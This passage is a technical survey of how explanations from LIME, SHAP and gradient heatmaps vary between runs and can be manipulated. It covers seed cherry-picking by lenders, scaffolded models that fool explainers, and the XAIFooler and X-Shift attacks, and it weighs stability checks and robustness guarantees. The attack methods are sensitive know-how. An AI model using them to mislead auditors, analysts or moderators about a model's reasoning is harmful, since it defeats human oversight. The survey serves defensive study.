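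S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, tests the order directly. Each time LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and asks whether a fresh set of copies would probably put them in the same order. It accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z · √(2v / n)

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the candidates' correlations with the unexplained part of the output, v is the variance of their difference for a single copy, and z is set by the confidence level. The 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined rerun are noisy. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many copies would pass it and starts again with that many. Applied to postcode and income, with 5,000 copies behind the original estimates and 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 54,000 copies.

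With up to 10,000 copies, S-LIME picked the same top four features in all 20 runs of the breast-cancer test. With up to 100,000, it picked the same top feature every time for both intensive-care patients. The fifth feature still varied in some cases, because two features had almost equal effects. A larger sample can't break an exact tie, so S-LIME stops at a preset maximum and picks one anyway. Listing the two features as tied would be more accurate and would give a lender fewer explanations to choose from.

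### Stability indices

A stability index condenses many runs into one number. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation over all pairs of R runs:

Consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(run a, run b)

With ten runs, this averages 45 correlations. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two top lists share by the number that appear in either, ignoring the order of the features. Visani and colleagues proposed two indices for LIME. One measures changes in which features it selects, and the other measures changes in their coefficients.

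The choice of measure can determine whether anyone notices a problem. On the credit data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the straight-line distance between two sets of scores flagged almost no pair of runs as unusual, while comparing the top three features flagged between 10% and 65% of pairs, depending on the model and the sampling scheme. Small changes in scores can reorder features whose scores are close, so an index for people who read ranked lists should compare ranks.

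Estimating a stability index takes fewer runs than computing precise average scores. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how well the scores of different features stay separated over repeated runs. For LIME and SHAP, this index barely changed with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look somewhat more distinct than they were.

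A surrogate can fit the model closely and still give different explanations from run to run, so users need to rerun the tool even when the measured fit is good. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree and ran each configuration 30 times on network traffic. In one configuration, the tree matched the detector almost perfectly on the altered copies, yet the top ten features had an average Jaccard index of only 0.71, meaning that two runs shared about eight of the ten. A tree can probably fit whichever 5,000 copies it receives, including the random variation in them.

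### Fixed seeds and deterministic variants

The quickest way to stop an explanation from changing between runs is to fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The same seed produces the same copies and so the same scores, which is useful for debugging and for checking that a report came from the stated procedure. But fixing the seed doesn't reduce the error. If the first run overstated the score for income by 0.08, every later run with that seed will overstate it by the same amount.

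A lender can also try ten seeds and publish the one that gives the explanation it likes best. This is the same as running the tool ten times, with the same 94% chance of success in the example. It may even be worse for the applicant, because an auditor who reruns the tool with the published seed will get the published explanation and may take this as confirmation. The auditor should use new seeds, or a regulator should assign the seed after the lender has fixed the model and settings.

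Shared seeds can mislead honest researchers too. Patel compared LIME explanations before and after rounding people's ages into broad bands, using the same seed for both. The median rank correlation was at least 0.986, higher than the 0.944 between two runs on unchanged data with different seeds. The correlation was higher because the paired runs shared their random copies, which hid the usual variation, not because rounding had made LIME more stable. Setting a seed also doesn't make all software repeatable. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the seed setting for Kernel SHAP does not control all of its randomness when the tool samples subsets.

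Deterministic variants remove the random copies. DLIME, from 2019, groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real records from the cluster nearest to the input. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires access to the training data and works poorly if few records lie nearby. A successor, *ITL-LIME* (2025), borrows real records from a related dataset when the user's own data are scarce. As expected for a method without random copies, it selected the same features in every run, while in one of the same tests standard LIME had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and S-LIME had 0.97. More usefully, *ITL-LIME* also reports a closer match to the model's behaviour near the input.

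Jobson instead smoothed the model by averaging its predictions over 100 slightly noisy versions of each point before running LIME. On a housing dataset, a score for how sharply explanations differ between records fell from 2.78 to 2.60. This small improvement required a hundred times as many queries, and the explanation then describes the smoothed model rather than the one that makes the decisions.

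### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose each run has a random error with variance σ², and the value the tool settles on differs by b from the one the reader wants to know. The expected squared error of an average over m independent runs is then

σ² / m + b²

Averaging more runs shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change b². In the film-review example, LIME's coefficient for "plot" settles at −0.03 instead of 0. If single runs had an error of 0.05, the 95% interval around an average of 11 runs would typically exclude zero, and the reader would be confident in the false conclusion that "plot" counted against the film.

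Real models can produce much larger biases. *Regional Explanations* found that LIME is poor at detecting features that matter only in some regions of the data. For one intrusion detector, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene measured a fit of 0.047 for the usual linear surrogate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. Averaging a thousand such surrogates would give a very precise estimate of a formula that describes almost nothing about the detector. BayesLIME reports the surrogate's misfit separately from the uncertainty in the scores, so a careful reader could notice this problem.

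Reducing the noise can introduce bias. Kernel SHAP can be made more stable by replacing its random background rows with a few representative ones, found by clustering. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, this made repeated runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features computed with the representative rows differed markedly from those computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

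Manipulation can also shift the average across runs. If an attacker has edited the input or built a scaffolded model, like the race-based classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the average converges on the false explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to the scaffolding attack if they use the usual perturbed copies of the input. A narrow credible interval would then make the false explanation more convincing.

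The variation between runs may still reveal such a model. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos argue in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* that attackers can hide manipulation in the ordinary randomness of explanation tools. To detect this, they ran LIME and SHAP 20 times on each case, reduced each explanation to a single number based on how quickly the top-ranked features recover the model's prediction, and measured how much that number varied. It varied more for scaffolded models than for unbiased ones. A threshold tuned on a tenth of the cases caught between 84% and 100% of the manipulated explanations in the rest. However, they had examples of the attack to tune on, while a defender facing an unknown model would not know how much variation to expect from an unmanipulated one. They also report no false-alarm rate.

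## Changing the input to change the explanation

An attacker who controls only the input can't choose which random copies LIME draws, but can choose the text, image or program that LIME has to explain. Most research on this route looks at attackers who want to change the explanation and keep the prediction. For text, Burger and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Given a document d, the attacker looks for an altered document d′ that makes

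Sim( e(d), e(d′) )

as small as possible, subject to four conditions:

1. f(d′) = f(d)
2. M(d, d′) ≥ δ
3. the number of replaced words is at most ε · n
4. d′ still contains the top k words of e(d)

Here e(d) is the explanation of d, Sim is a similarity score for two explanations, f(d) is the classifier's label for d, M measures how close two texts are in meaning, and n is the number of distinct words in d. The researcher sets the limits δ and ε. The fourth condition stops the attacker from replacing the words that the explanation ranks highest, because replacing them would change the explanation for a trivial reason.

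This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the explanation changes enough. A malware author who wants the explanation to cite one particular harmless feature needs a targeted attack, which is harder.

### XAIFooler's word search

XAIFooler first sets aside very common words and LIME's top k words. It orders the remaining words by how much deleting each one alone changes the prediction, then goes down the list trying close synonyms with the same part of speech. After each trial, it runs LIME on the new text and computes the rank-biased overlap between the old and new explanations. It keeps a swap only if the overlap falls further and the new text meets the conditions. The method doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier.

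In one example, a patient describes a skin rash that gets worse in winter, a need to moisturise regularly, and joint pain. XAIFooler replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The word "joint" fell from third to eleventh place in LIME's explanation, while the classifier's diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. A doctor who looked only at the top five words would no longer see "joint". Peptic ulcers are a strange diagnosis for these symptoms, so the classifier may have been relying on odd features even on the original text.

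Burger and colleagues attacked three classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on each of the three datasets from their noise test. They tracked the top five words for film reviews, the top three for symptom descriptions and the top two for the short gender-bias texts. The main text gives the edit limit as 10% of the words, but with at least three swaps allowed, which is more than a quarter of an 11-word text. The appendix gives the limit as 20%.

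Compared with LIME's inherent instability, XAIFooler raised the score for how far the top words moved by 128%, and a measure of disagreement in their order by 101%. The share of top words that stayed in the top list fell by only 14.63%. Averaging the published results over the nine combinations of classifier and dataset gives these figures:

| | Change in rank of the top words | Top words that stay in the top list |
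|---|---|---|
| LIME on the unchanged text | 2.7 | 85% |
| Random synonym swaps | 3.5 | 79% |
| XAIFooler | 6.1 | 73% |

The two measures differ because a word that drops from third to eleventh place adds eight places to the first measure but removes only one word from the top list in the second. For film reviews, about 4.1 of the top five words stayed in the top five without an attack, and about 3.7 stayed after one. The typical attack therefore displaced about half a word more than LIME's own noise. Random swaps made without a search account for about a fifth of the extra loss on film reviews and about half of it across all nine combinations.

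Some texts are much easier to manipulate than others, so an attacker with many to choose from could do better than these averages. The edits also make the writing less natural. For the symptom descriptions, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a language model, rose from about 12 to between 39 and 49.

Burger and colleagues also attacked the explanations for 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. In the tweet they print, XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", a word the tweet already contained. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first, and "liberals", the target of the tweet's anger, fell from first to second. Part of this change is probably correct, because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, and deleting "thinking" now removes two words instead of one. A moderator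 would also still see "liberals" near the top.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest swaps needed to change an explanation. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten altered versions of a text, combines and mutates the best ones, and repeats this for up to ten generations. They counted an attack as successful when the similarity of the explanations fell below a threshold. With a 50% threshold and one version of rank-biased overlap as the similarity measure, the genetic algorithm succeeded on about half of the gender-bias texts and about half of the symptom descriptions, compared with 45% and 22% for XAIFooler's search. These rates come from about 20 texts per dataset and depend heavily on the similarity measure.

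Sometimes one swap was enough, such as changing "really sick" to "truly sick" in a symptom description, which cut the similarity to 49%. Other successful attacks broke the rule about preserving meaning. One search replaced "knees" with "hips" in a description of a rash. The swap passed the automatic checks because the two words are close neighbours in the word database, but a doctor would want a different explanation for a rash in a different place.

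### Why small changes move heatmaps

Research on these attacks began with images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered pictures from two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so slightly that people could not see the difference. The classifiers gave the altered pictures the same labels, but the heatmaps changed dramatically with all three explanation methods they tried.

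Their account of the cause rests on curvature. If an attacker adds a small change δ to an image x, the output and its gradient become approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H(x) δ

where H(x), the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The attacker needs a direction in which the slope is almost zero, so the output stays the same, but the curvature is high, so the gradient changes.

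Suppose a model computes f = a + 50b², and an explanation scores each input by its gradient. At b = 0, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, so only a gets a nonzero score. Raising b to 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the output, but it raises the gradient for b to 2. The explanation now ranks b first, with twice the score of a.

*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an ordinary attack as pushing an image across the boundary between two labels, and an attack on the explanation as moving the image along the boundary's contour. This is like following a contour line around a hill, where the height stays the same while the steepest direction keeps changing. Images have thousands of pixels, so an attacker has many directions to try.

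Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the edge, so a tiny change to the input that crosses an edge can change the heatmap abruptly.

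Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, supported the curvature account by computing explanations from a copy of the network with smooth units, whose sharpness depends on a number β. They proved that the maximum change in the explanation is proportional to β. In their experiments, lowering β restored the original heatmap for manipulated images. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed much more computation. However, a heatmap computed from the smoothed copy describes that copy instead of the network that made the prediction.

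LIME fits its coefficients to the classifier's responses to partial copies of the text. It doesn't compute slopes, so this account doesn't apply to it directly. But swapping a word changes every copy that keeps that word, so the classifier may respond differently to hundreds of copies, and LIME's coefficients may change, even if the full text gets the same label.

### Recent attacks on image explanations

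The early image attacks needed gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents one that needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations. For a photo of a dog, the attack takes the second most likely label, say "cat", and picks a picture that the classifier labels "cat" with high confidence. It then blends the parts of the cat picture that score highest in the explanation faintly into the dog photo, in one step.

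Pesce and colleagues measured success by the total change in the explanation, as a percentage of the original scores, and compared it with the effect of random noise. For a vision transformer explained with DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, one faint blend changed the explanation by 71.9%, against 31.5% for noise. The classifier's confidence changed by only about one percentage point. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the same blend changed the explanation only slightly more than noise did, by 37.6% against 35.4%. When the attack altered fewer pixels, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did. The measure doesn't show whether the heatmap still covers the dog, because scattered changes in thousands of pixel scores can add up to a large total.

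In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tried to steer the heatmap towards something the attacker chooses. They attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The heatmap shows how well each patch of the image matches the text. Their attack, X-Shift, adjusts pixels so that the patches match a different text while the image as a whole keeps its label. In one example, the heatmap moved off a bench and onto the background, but CLIP still labelled the picture "bench".

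In Babadi and Karimipour's tests on three versions of CLIP, the attack changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.4 percentage points. The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on the MS-COCO photo collection and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An index of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same, and on Flickr30k roughly 84% to 93% did. Their conclusion that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated" is therefore too strong.

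How well X-Shift steers the heatmap is also in some doubt. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the main term that pulls the heatmap towards the chosen text, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. They still conclude that this term drives the shift.

### Attacks on predictions that also disturb explanations

An ordinary adversarial attack tries to change the prediction, and the explanation usually changes with it. Babadi and Karimipour ran two standard attacks of this kind on two photos and allowed them pixel changes 32 times as large as X-Shift's. These attacks moved the heatmaps further than X-Shift did, but they also changed the label every time. A good explanation method should produce a new explanation for a new label, so these heatmap changes are not evidence against the method.

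*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes an explanation-preserving attack on text, in which an attacker replaces words so that the classifier mislabels the sentence but the replacements still get low scores in the explanation. A reader who checks only the top-scoring words would not notice the replacements.

An attack that fails to change a model's predictions can still change its explanations by accident. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, on phishing, network intrusion and encrypted-traffic data. One of the attacks, ZOO, nudges each feature slightly and estimates the slope from the change in output. XGBoost's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so most nudges give a slope of zero and ZOO's changes to the input are close to random. On the phishing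 data, XGBoost's SHAP scores drifted under ZOO even though its accuracy averaged 0.980, compared with 0.981 without an attack.

Rajhans and Khawarey summarise the drift in an Explainability Stability Index:

ESI = 1 − average over ε of [ D(ε) / D(ε_max) ]

where D(ε) is the mean change in the SHAP scores when the attack may change each feature by up to ε. The index was 0.06 to 0.16 for XGBoost and 0.14 to 0.29 for random forests. A value of 0.11 means that the drift, averaged over all attack sizes, was 89% of its maximum. It doesn't reveal whether that maximum was large or trivial, because the formula divides it out, as Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge. The gap between the two kinds of model also varied with the random seed. On one of the four datasets, random forests had the higher index in only three of five runs.

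The finding that SHAP scores can change while the label stays the same is better supported. A criminal who tries to evade the detector and fails could unintentionally leave an analyst with a correct alert but a confusing explanation.

This fits with Mia and Pritom's failures on similar data. They counted an attack on gradient-based explanations as successful only if the new explanation closely matched a chosen target. Even in the successful case they show, the feature ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the original. On security data, it seems much easier to disturb an explanation by editing the input than to steer it toward a chosen target.

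### Is the changed explanation wrong?

Editing an input may change how the model processes it. The new explanation would then be correct, and the attack would have shown that the model is erratic, not the explanation method. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* against attacks that only require the label to stay the same, since a two-class classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time.

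Ju and colleagues showed that this can happen, using a model whose evidence is visible. Its first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and its second part sees only those words when it decides whether the review is positive. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, kept the label the same, and searched for edits that changed the selection. When they replaced 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had an edited version in which the model selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20%, the figure was 50.5%. A faithful explanation would have had to change completely in those cases.

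This experiment shows that models can switch evidence after small edits, but not how often such switches explain XAIFooler's results, because the search looked for the worst case. A model limited to a fifth of the words might also switch between two equally useful ones, such as "dull" and "boring", more readily than a classifier that uses the whole sentence.

The clearest way to tell whether the model or the explanation method is erratic is to use a model whose rule is known. The film-review classifier from the LIME example ignores the word "plot". Replacing "plot" with "story" doesn't change how it classifies a review, so any lasting change in the other words' scores would come from LIME. Nobody can write down such a rule for BERT, so researchers have to rely on more indirect evidence.

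**Exact explanation methods** rule out estimation error. Rajhans and Khawarey used TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree models, so the drift they measured reflects real differences in how the model responds around the edited input. Plain gradients are also exact. In the two-input example, 2 is the correct slope for b after the change, but it could still mislead a reader who wants to know what produced the output, because b contributed only 0.02 to it.

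LIME explains a text using random altered copies of it, so its explanation can vary between runs. XAIFooler keeps the word swaps that appear to change LIME's explanation most, and some of those changes will be due to chance. Rerunning LIME many times on the finished text, with new random copies each time, would show how much of the change persists. A persistent change could still come from either the model or LIME.

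**Deletion tests** compare how much a word matters before and after the edit. In the medical example, a researcher could delete "joint" from both versions of the text and record how far the probability of peptic ulcers falls. If the probability falls equally in both, the classifier relies on "joint" as much as before, and the word's drop to eleventh place in LIME's explanation is misleading. If it falls less in the edited version, the lower ranking reflects a real change. Ju and colleagues warn that such a test is itself a kind of explanation method. They compared three methods and could make any of them score best by changing how the test removed words, so a result should hold for several ways of removing words.

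X-Shift provides some evidence of a fault in the explanation. CLIP takes its label from one summary of the whole image, while the heatmap comes from separate descriptions of the patches. X-Shift changes the patch descriptions but keeps the label the same, so the heatmap may move even if the basis for the label doesn't. A more direct test would be to cover the bench and check whether the label changes.

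In their work on XAIFooler, Burger and colleagues write that they do not know whether some classifiers amplify LIME's instability. Ju and colleagues recommend testing explanation methods on models hardened against adversarial inputs and excluding low-confidence predictions. If explanations still changed a lot under those conditions, the model would be less likely to be the cause.

The attacker may not care whether the explanation method or the detector is at fault, but the defender has to fix a different thing in each case. Suppose a malware author edits a program so that the detector flags it mainly for opening a web connection. The explanation is then true, and the analyst may still dismiss the alert. A better explanation method would report the same harmless feature, so the detector has to become less sensitive to such edits. Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on attacked phishing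 examples, and its average accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 0.37 to 0.76. Accuracy measures only predictions, so its explanations might not have improved as much.

### Access and cost

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues, text | Predictions, and a way to run LIME | About 3 to 7 minutes for the shortest texts, over 9 for some film reviews |
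| Pesce and colleagues, images | Predictions, explanations and a stock of other images | One step |
| Babadi and Karimipour, CLIP | Gradients from the model | About 400 steps |
| Mia and Pritom, gradient-based explanations | A target explanation and sample data | About 2 to 27 minutes, mostly without success |
| Rajhans and Khawarey, tree models | Prediction scores | 150 queries, or about 1,000 for ZOO on the phishing data |

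These attacks take little computing power for someone with a copy of the model. XAIFooler's times come from a single workstation graphics card. An attack on a remote service would be much harder to hide, because every candidate word needs a new LIME explanation. Trying 40 candidates on one symptom description, with the 2,500 copies per explanation that Burger and colleagues used, would take 100,000 queries. The service's owner could notice that many near-identical texts from one customer.

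X-Shift follows gradients through the model, which in practice usually requires a copy of it, although Babadi and Karimipour describe the attack as needing no access to the model's parameters. An attacker can realistically get a copy of CLIP because anyone can download it. The attack is weaker if the attacker has a different version of CLIP from the one being attacked. The overlap of the top patches was 0.59 to 0.86 when the versions differed, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 when they matched.

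A malware author faces further obstacles. The security company may restrict who can buy its detector, and the analyst's dashboard may use an explanation method or settings that the author doesn't know. The program must also still work after it is edited. Rajhans and Khawarey changed each feature independently, which can produce network traffic with impossible combinations of packets and bytes. Phishers have more freedom because they design their own web addresses and pages.

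The text experiments limit how much an attacker can edit an original text or change its meaning, but some attackers have no original to stay close to. Someone writing an abusive post, for example, could draft fifty versions of the same insult, run LIME on each using a copy of the filter, and post the one whose explanation looks most innocent. This is simpler than XAIFooler and allows larger changes, although a moderator who reads the post would still see the insult.

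## Stability checks and mathematical guarantees

An attacker who changes an explanation by editing the input, as in XAIFooler, has usually searched for an edit with an unusually large effect. Other small edits to the same text should often undo part of that effect, so a defender can look for manipulation by making such edits and checking whether the explanation changes.

### How a stability check works

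1. Run the explanation method several times on the unchanged input, with new random seeds, and record how similar the runs are to each other. This gives the normal spread.
2. Make several small edits that should not matter, such as swapping a word for a synonym or changing a measurement by less than its rounding error. Keep the edits that leave the prediction as it was.
3. Explain each edited version with the same settings and compare the result with the runs from step 1.
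4. Flag the input if the edited versions differ from the original by clearly more than the original runs differ from one another.

Suppose a filter labels an email as phishing, and LIME attributes this mostly to the greeting. An analyst runs LIME ten times on the email. Pairs of runs have an average similarity of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the analyst sets a threshold two standard deviations lower, at 0.70. The analyst then runs LIME on five edited versions of the email and compares the results with the original runs. The similarities are 0.79, 0.76, 0.58, 0.81 and 0.61, so two of the five fall below the threshold.

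Whether that should count as an alarm depends on how often it happens to untouched emails. Say that 2% of harmless edits fall below the line by chance, that half of them do so when someone has manipulated the email, and that ten of the 10,000 alerts in a day are manipulated. If the five edits behave independently, the rules compare as follows:

| Edits that must fall below the line | False alarms per day | Manipulated emails caught | Share of flags that are real |
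|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | About 960 | 9.7 of 10 | 1% |
| Two of five | About 38 | 8.1 of 10 | 17% |
| Three of five | Fewer than one | 5 of 10 | 87% |

Real edits are not fully independent, because they all share one email and the same ten baseline runs. Chance crossings will therefore cluster, and the stricter rules will raise more false alarms than the table shows. The actual catch rate will also be lower than estimated if the attacker knows about the check, because the attacker can search for a text whose explanation stays stable under small edits.

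The check needs 15 LIME runs, or 75,000 queries at the default setting. Running it on all 10,000 alerts would take 750 million queries a day. If analysts ran it only when they were about to dismiss an alert because of its explanation, perhaps 200 times a day, it would take 15 million.

A flag doesn't prove that anyone attacked the input, because two features of nearly equal importance can also trigger one. The sensible response is to ignore the explanation and look at the email.

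On some data, explanations normally vary so much between runs that a stability check is useless. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran LIME and SHAP with two seeds each on five security datasets and measured what percentage of the top ten features the two runs shared. On phishing sites, LIME's runs shared 56% and SHAP's 77%. On PDF malware, which had 135 features, they shared only 12% and 17%, while two random picks of ten features would share about 7%. With that much noise, almost any explanation falls within the normal spread, so the defender has to draw many more samples per run before the check can detect anything unusual.

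The edits must also actually be harmless. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives an example in which replacing "play" with "toy" in "while i play tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh to first in the explanation's word ranking and cut the similarity between the two explanations to 28.9%. But "i toy tennis" is not English, and a classifier may well process it differently. A defender who generates edits automatically will get many like this, and each one can cause a false alarm.

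### Four ways to score similarity

Whether a check flags an input depends heavily on how it scores similarity. The Jaccard index, as before, looks only at which features two lists share and ignores their order. Kendall's tau distance normally counts the pairs of features that the two lists put in opposite order. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each feature moved. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) looks at the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average of how much the lists overlap:

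RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

A_d and B_d are the first d entries of each list, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the top positions.

Take the explanations "heartburn, eat, vomit" and "heartburn, choking, puked". They share one of one word at the first depth, one of two at the second and one of three at the third. With p = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so

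RBO = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.125 × 1/3 ≈ 0.667

Two identical lists of three words would score only 0.875, because the rest of the weight belongs to positions beyond the third. This pair reaches 76% of that maximum. Burger, Walter and Le add a term to the formula that brings the score for identical lists up to 1, and their version gives this pair 0.708. A threshold of "50% similar" is therefore slightly different in each version.

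The measures can give opposite results about which change is large. In the table below, the first case is the heartburn pair. In the second, the same ten words appear, but the last moves to the top and the others each drop one place.

| Measure (1 = identical) | Heartburn pair | Last of ten words moves to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Kendall, counting reversed pairs | Needs a rule for missing words | 0.80 |
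| Kendall, counting mismatched positions | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Spearman's footrule, with a penalty for missing words | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| RBO with p = 0.5, as a share of its maximum | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The table has two rows for Kendall because Burger, Walter and colleagues' 2025 paper prints a nonstandard formula under that name, which counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words. If the last of ten words moves to first place, every position changes and the similarity is zero, although only 9 of the 45 pairs of words have changed order.

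This matters for reading their main experiment. They attacked LIME's explanations of a DistilBERT classifier by swapping words, and counted an attack as successful once the similarity fell below a threshold. They generated 50 attacked texts for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset. At a 50% threshold the success rates were:

| Measure | Gender-bias texts | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
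| Kendall (mismatched positions) | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 98% |
| Spearman | 83% | 92% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard weighted by the words' scores | 0% | 2% |

The same kind of attack on the same classifier therefore appears to succeed nearly always or almost never, depending on the measure. Each measure also guided the choice of word swaps, so the rows don't describe identical texts, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Burger, Walter and colleagues attribute the Kendall result to LIME's inherent instability, which is enough to push the score below the threshold with little help from the attacker. A stability check that used Kendall with a fixed 50% threshold would flag nearly every input, while one that used weighted Jaccard would flag almost none, because the top words carry most of the weight and rarely leave the list.

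Plain Jaccard has a similar fault. Two lists of equal length score 0.5 when a third of the words in each are missing from the other. Burger, Walter and Le think an attacker can't replace that many words and consistently keep the meaning of a text, but LIME's natural variation can move enough words in and out of the list to lower the score too much.

To interpret a published attack success rate, readers need to know the measure, the threshold, and the score that two runs on the unchanged text would get. The first step of a stability check supplies that score. A defender should choose a measure that matches what the analyst sees. If the dashboard shows five ranked words, RBO with most of its weight on the top five is reasonable, but a measure that reacts to the fifteenth word is not.

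### Giving credit for synonyms

All of these measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words. If an attacker replaces one with the other and LIME ranks the new word where the old one was, the explanation has hardly changed for a human reader, but the score drops. Burger, Walter and colleagues correct for this by pairing each replaced word with its replacement and giving credit from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for perfect synonyms. They base the credit on word vectors, which lie close together for words that occur in similar contexts.

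Suppose "vomit" and "puked" get a credit of 0.8. The heartburn pair's overlap at the third depth rises from 1/3 to 1.8/3, which raises the RBO from 0.667 to 0.70. Jaccard rises from 1/5 to 1.8/5, or 0.36. As printed, the Jaccard version can't reach 1 after any swap, because the denominator still counts both words.

When Burger, Walter and colleagues rescored their successful attacks this way, the success rate on the gender-bias texts at the 50% threshold fell from 88% to 0% under Jaccard and from 83% to 2% under Spearman, but stayed at 40% under RBO with p = 0.5. This suggests that much of the apparent damage under Jaccard and Spearman was only a change in how the same reason was worded.

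The correction probably goes too far, though. They did not run new attacks against the corrected measures, and an attacker who targeted those measures would do better. Word vectors also give some credit to words that are not synonyms, such as "knees" and "hips".

### What it means for an explanation to be robust

A robustness definition covers every possible edit of a certain kind, not just the handful tried in a stability check. Noppel and Wressnegger express the common definitions in terms of the explanation h(x) of an input x, the predicted label F(x), the distance d between inputs and the distance D between explanations.

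**Bounded change near an input** means that no small edit can move the explanation far:

if d(x, x̃) ≤ δ, then D(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ ε

**Lipschitz continuity** ties the change in the explanation to the size of the edit:

D(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ K · d(x, x̃)

A smaller K gives a stronger guarantee. Lipschitz continuity implies bounded change with ε = Kδ, so with K = 2 an edit of size 0.1 can move the explanation by at most 0.2. Bounded change doesn't imply Lipschitz continuity, because it allows the explanation to jump by ε between two almost identical inputs. For the earlier model f = a + 50b² with gradients as explanations, K is 100, so raising b by 0.02 changed its gradient by 2. In a network made of flat pieces, the gradient jumps where the pieces meet, so no finite K works.

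**The same-prediction restriction** applies either rule only to pairs with F(x) = F(x̃), because a new label should get a new explanation. The defender therefore has no guarantee against an attacker who changes the label and the explanation together.

Each definition can hold around one input or around all of them. Establishing it for all inputs is much harder, since a δ that suits an input deep inside a class may be far too large for one near the boundary. Noppel and Wressnegger also found that different researchers use the same phrase for different definitions. One group uses "attributional robustness" to mean Lipschitz continuity, while another uses it to mean bounded change under the same-prediction restriction. A buyer who reads that an explanation method is robust should ask for the formula and the values of δ, ε or K, because a guarantee may be true but useless if δ is tiny or ε is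 huge.

### Smoothing, combining and retraining

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input as an approximation to Lipschitz stability. The variant UniGrad uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise, and NoiseGrad adds noise to the model's weights. Smoothing works when the slope jumps back and forth over distances shorter than the noise, because the jumps cancel out, but it doesn't help when the slope changes steadily. In the model f = a + 50b², for example, the average slope in b over symmetric noise around b = 0.02 is still 2, so the attack would also succeed against the smoothed explanation.

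A defender can also average several explanation methods, because an attacker usually targets one method and the others stay close to the original explanation. If an attack raises a feature's score by 0.8 in one of four methods and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.2. In an example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, an attacker forged the heatmap of one gradient method, but the mean of several methods still resembled the unmanipulated one.

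The protection depends on how different the methods are. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks carry over to some extent between methods of the same family, and that an attacker can aim for this. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input, so averaging those two is probably a weak defence. The average also lacks a clear meaning, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

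Robust training changes the model instead of the explanation method. For gradients, the change in the explanation between two inputs can't exceed the curvature added up along the path between them. A developer can therefore add a penalty for curvature to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ · ‖H‖

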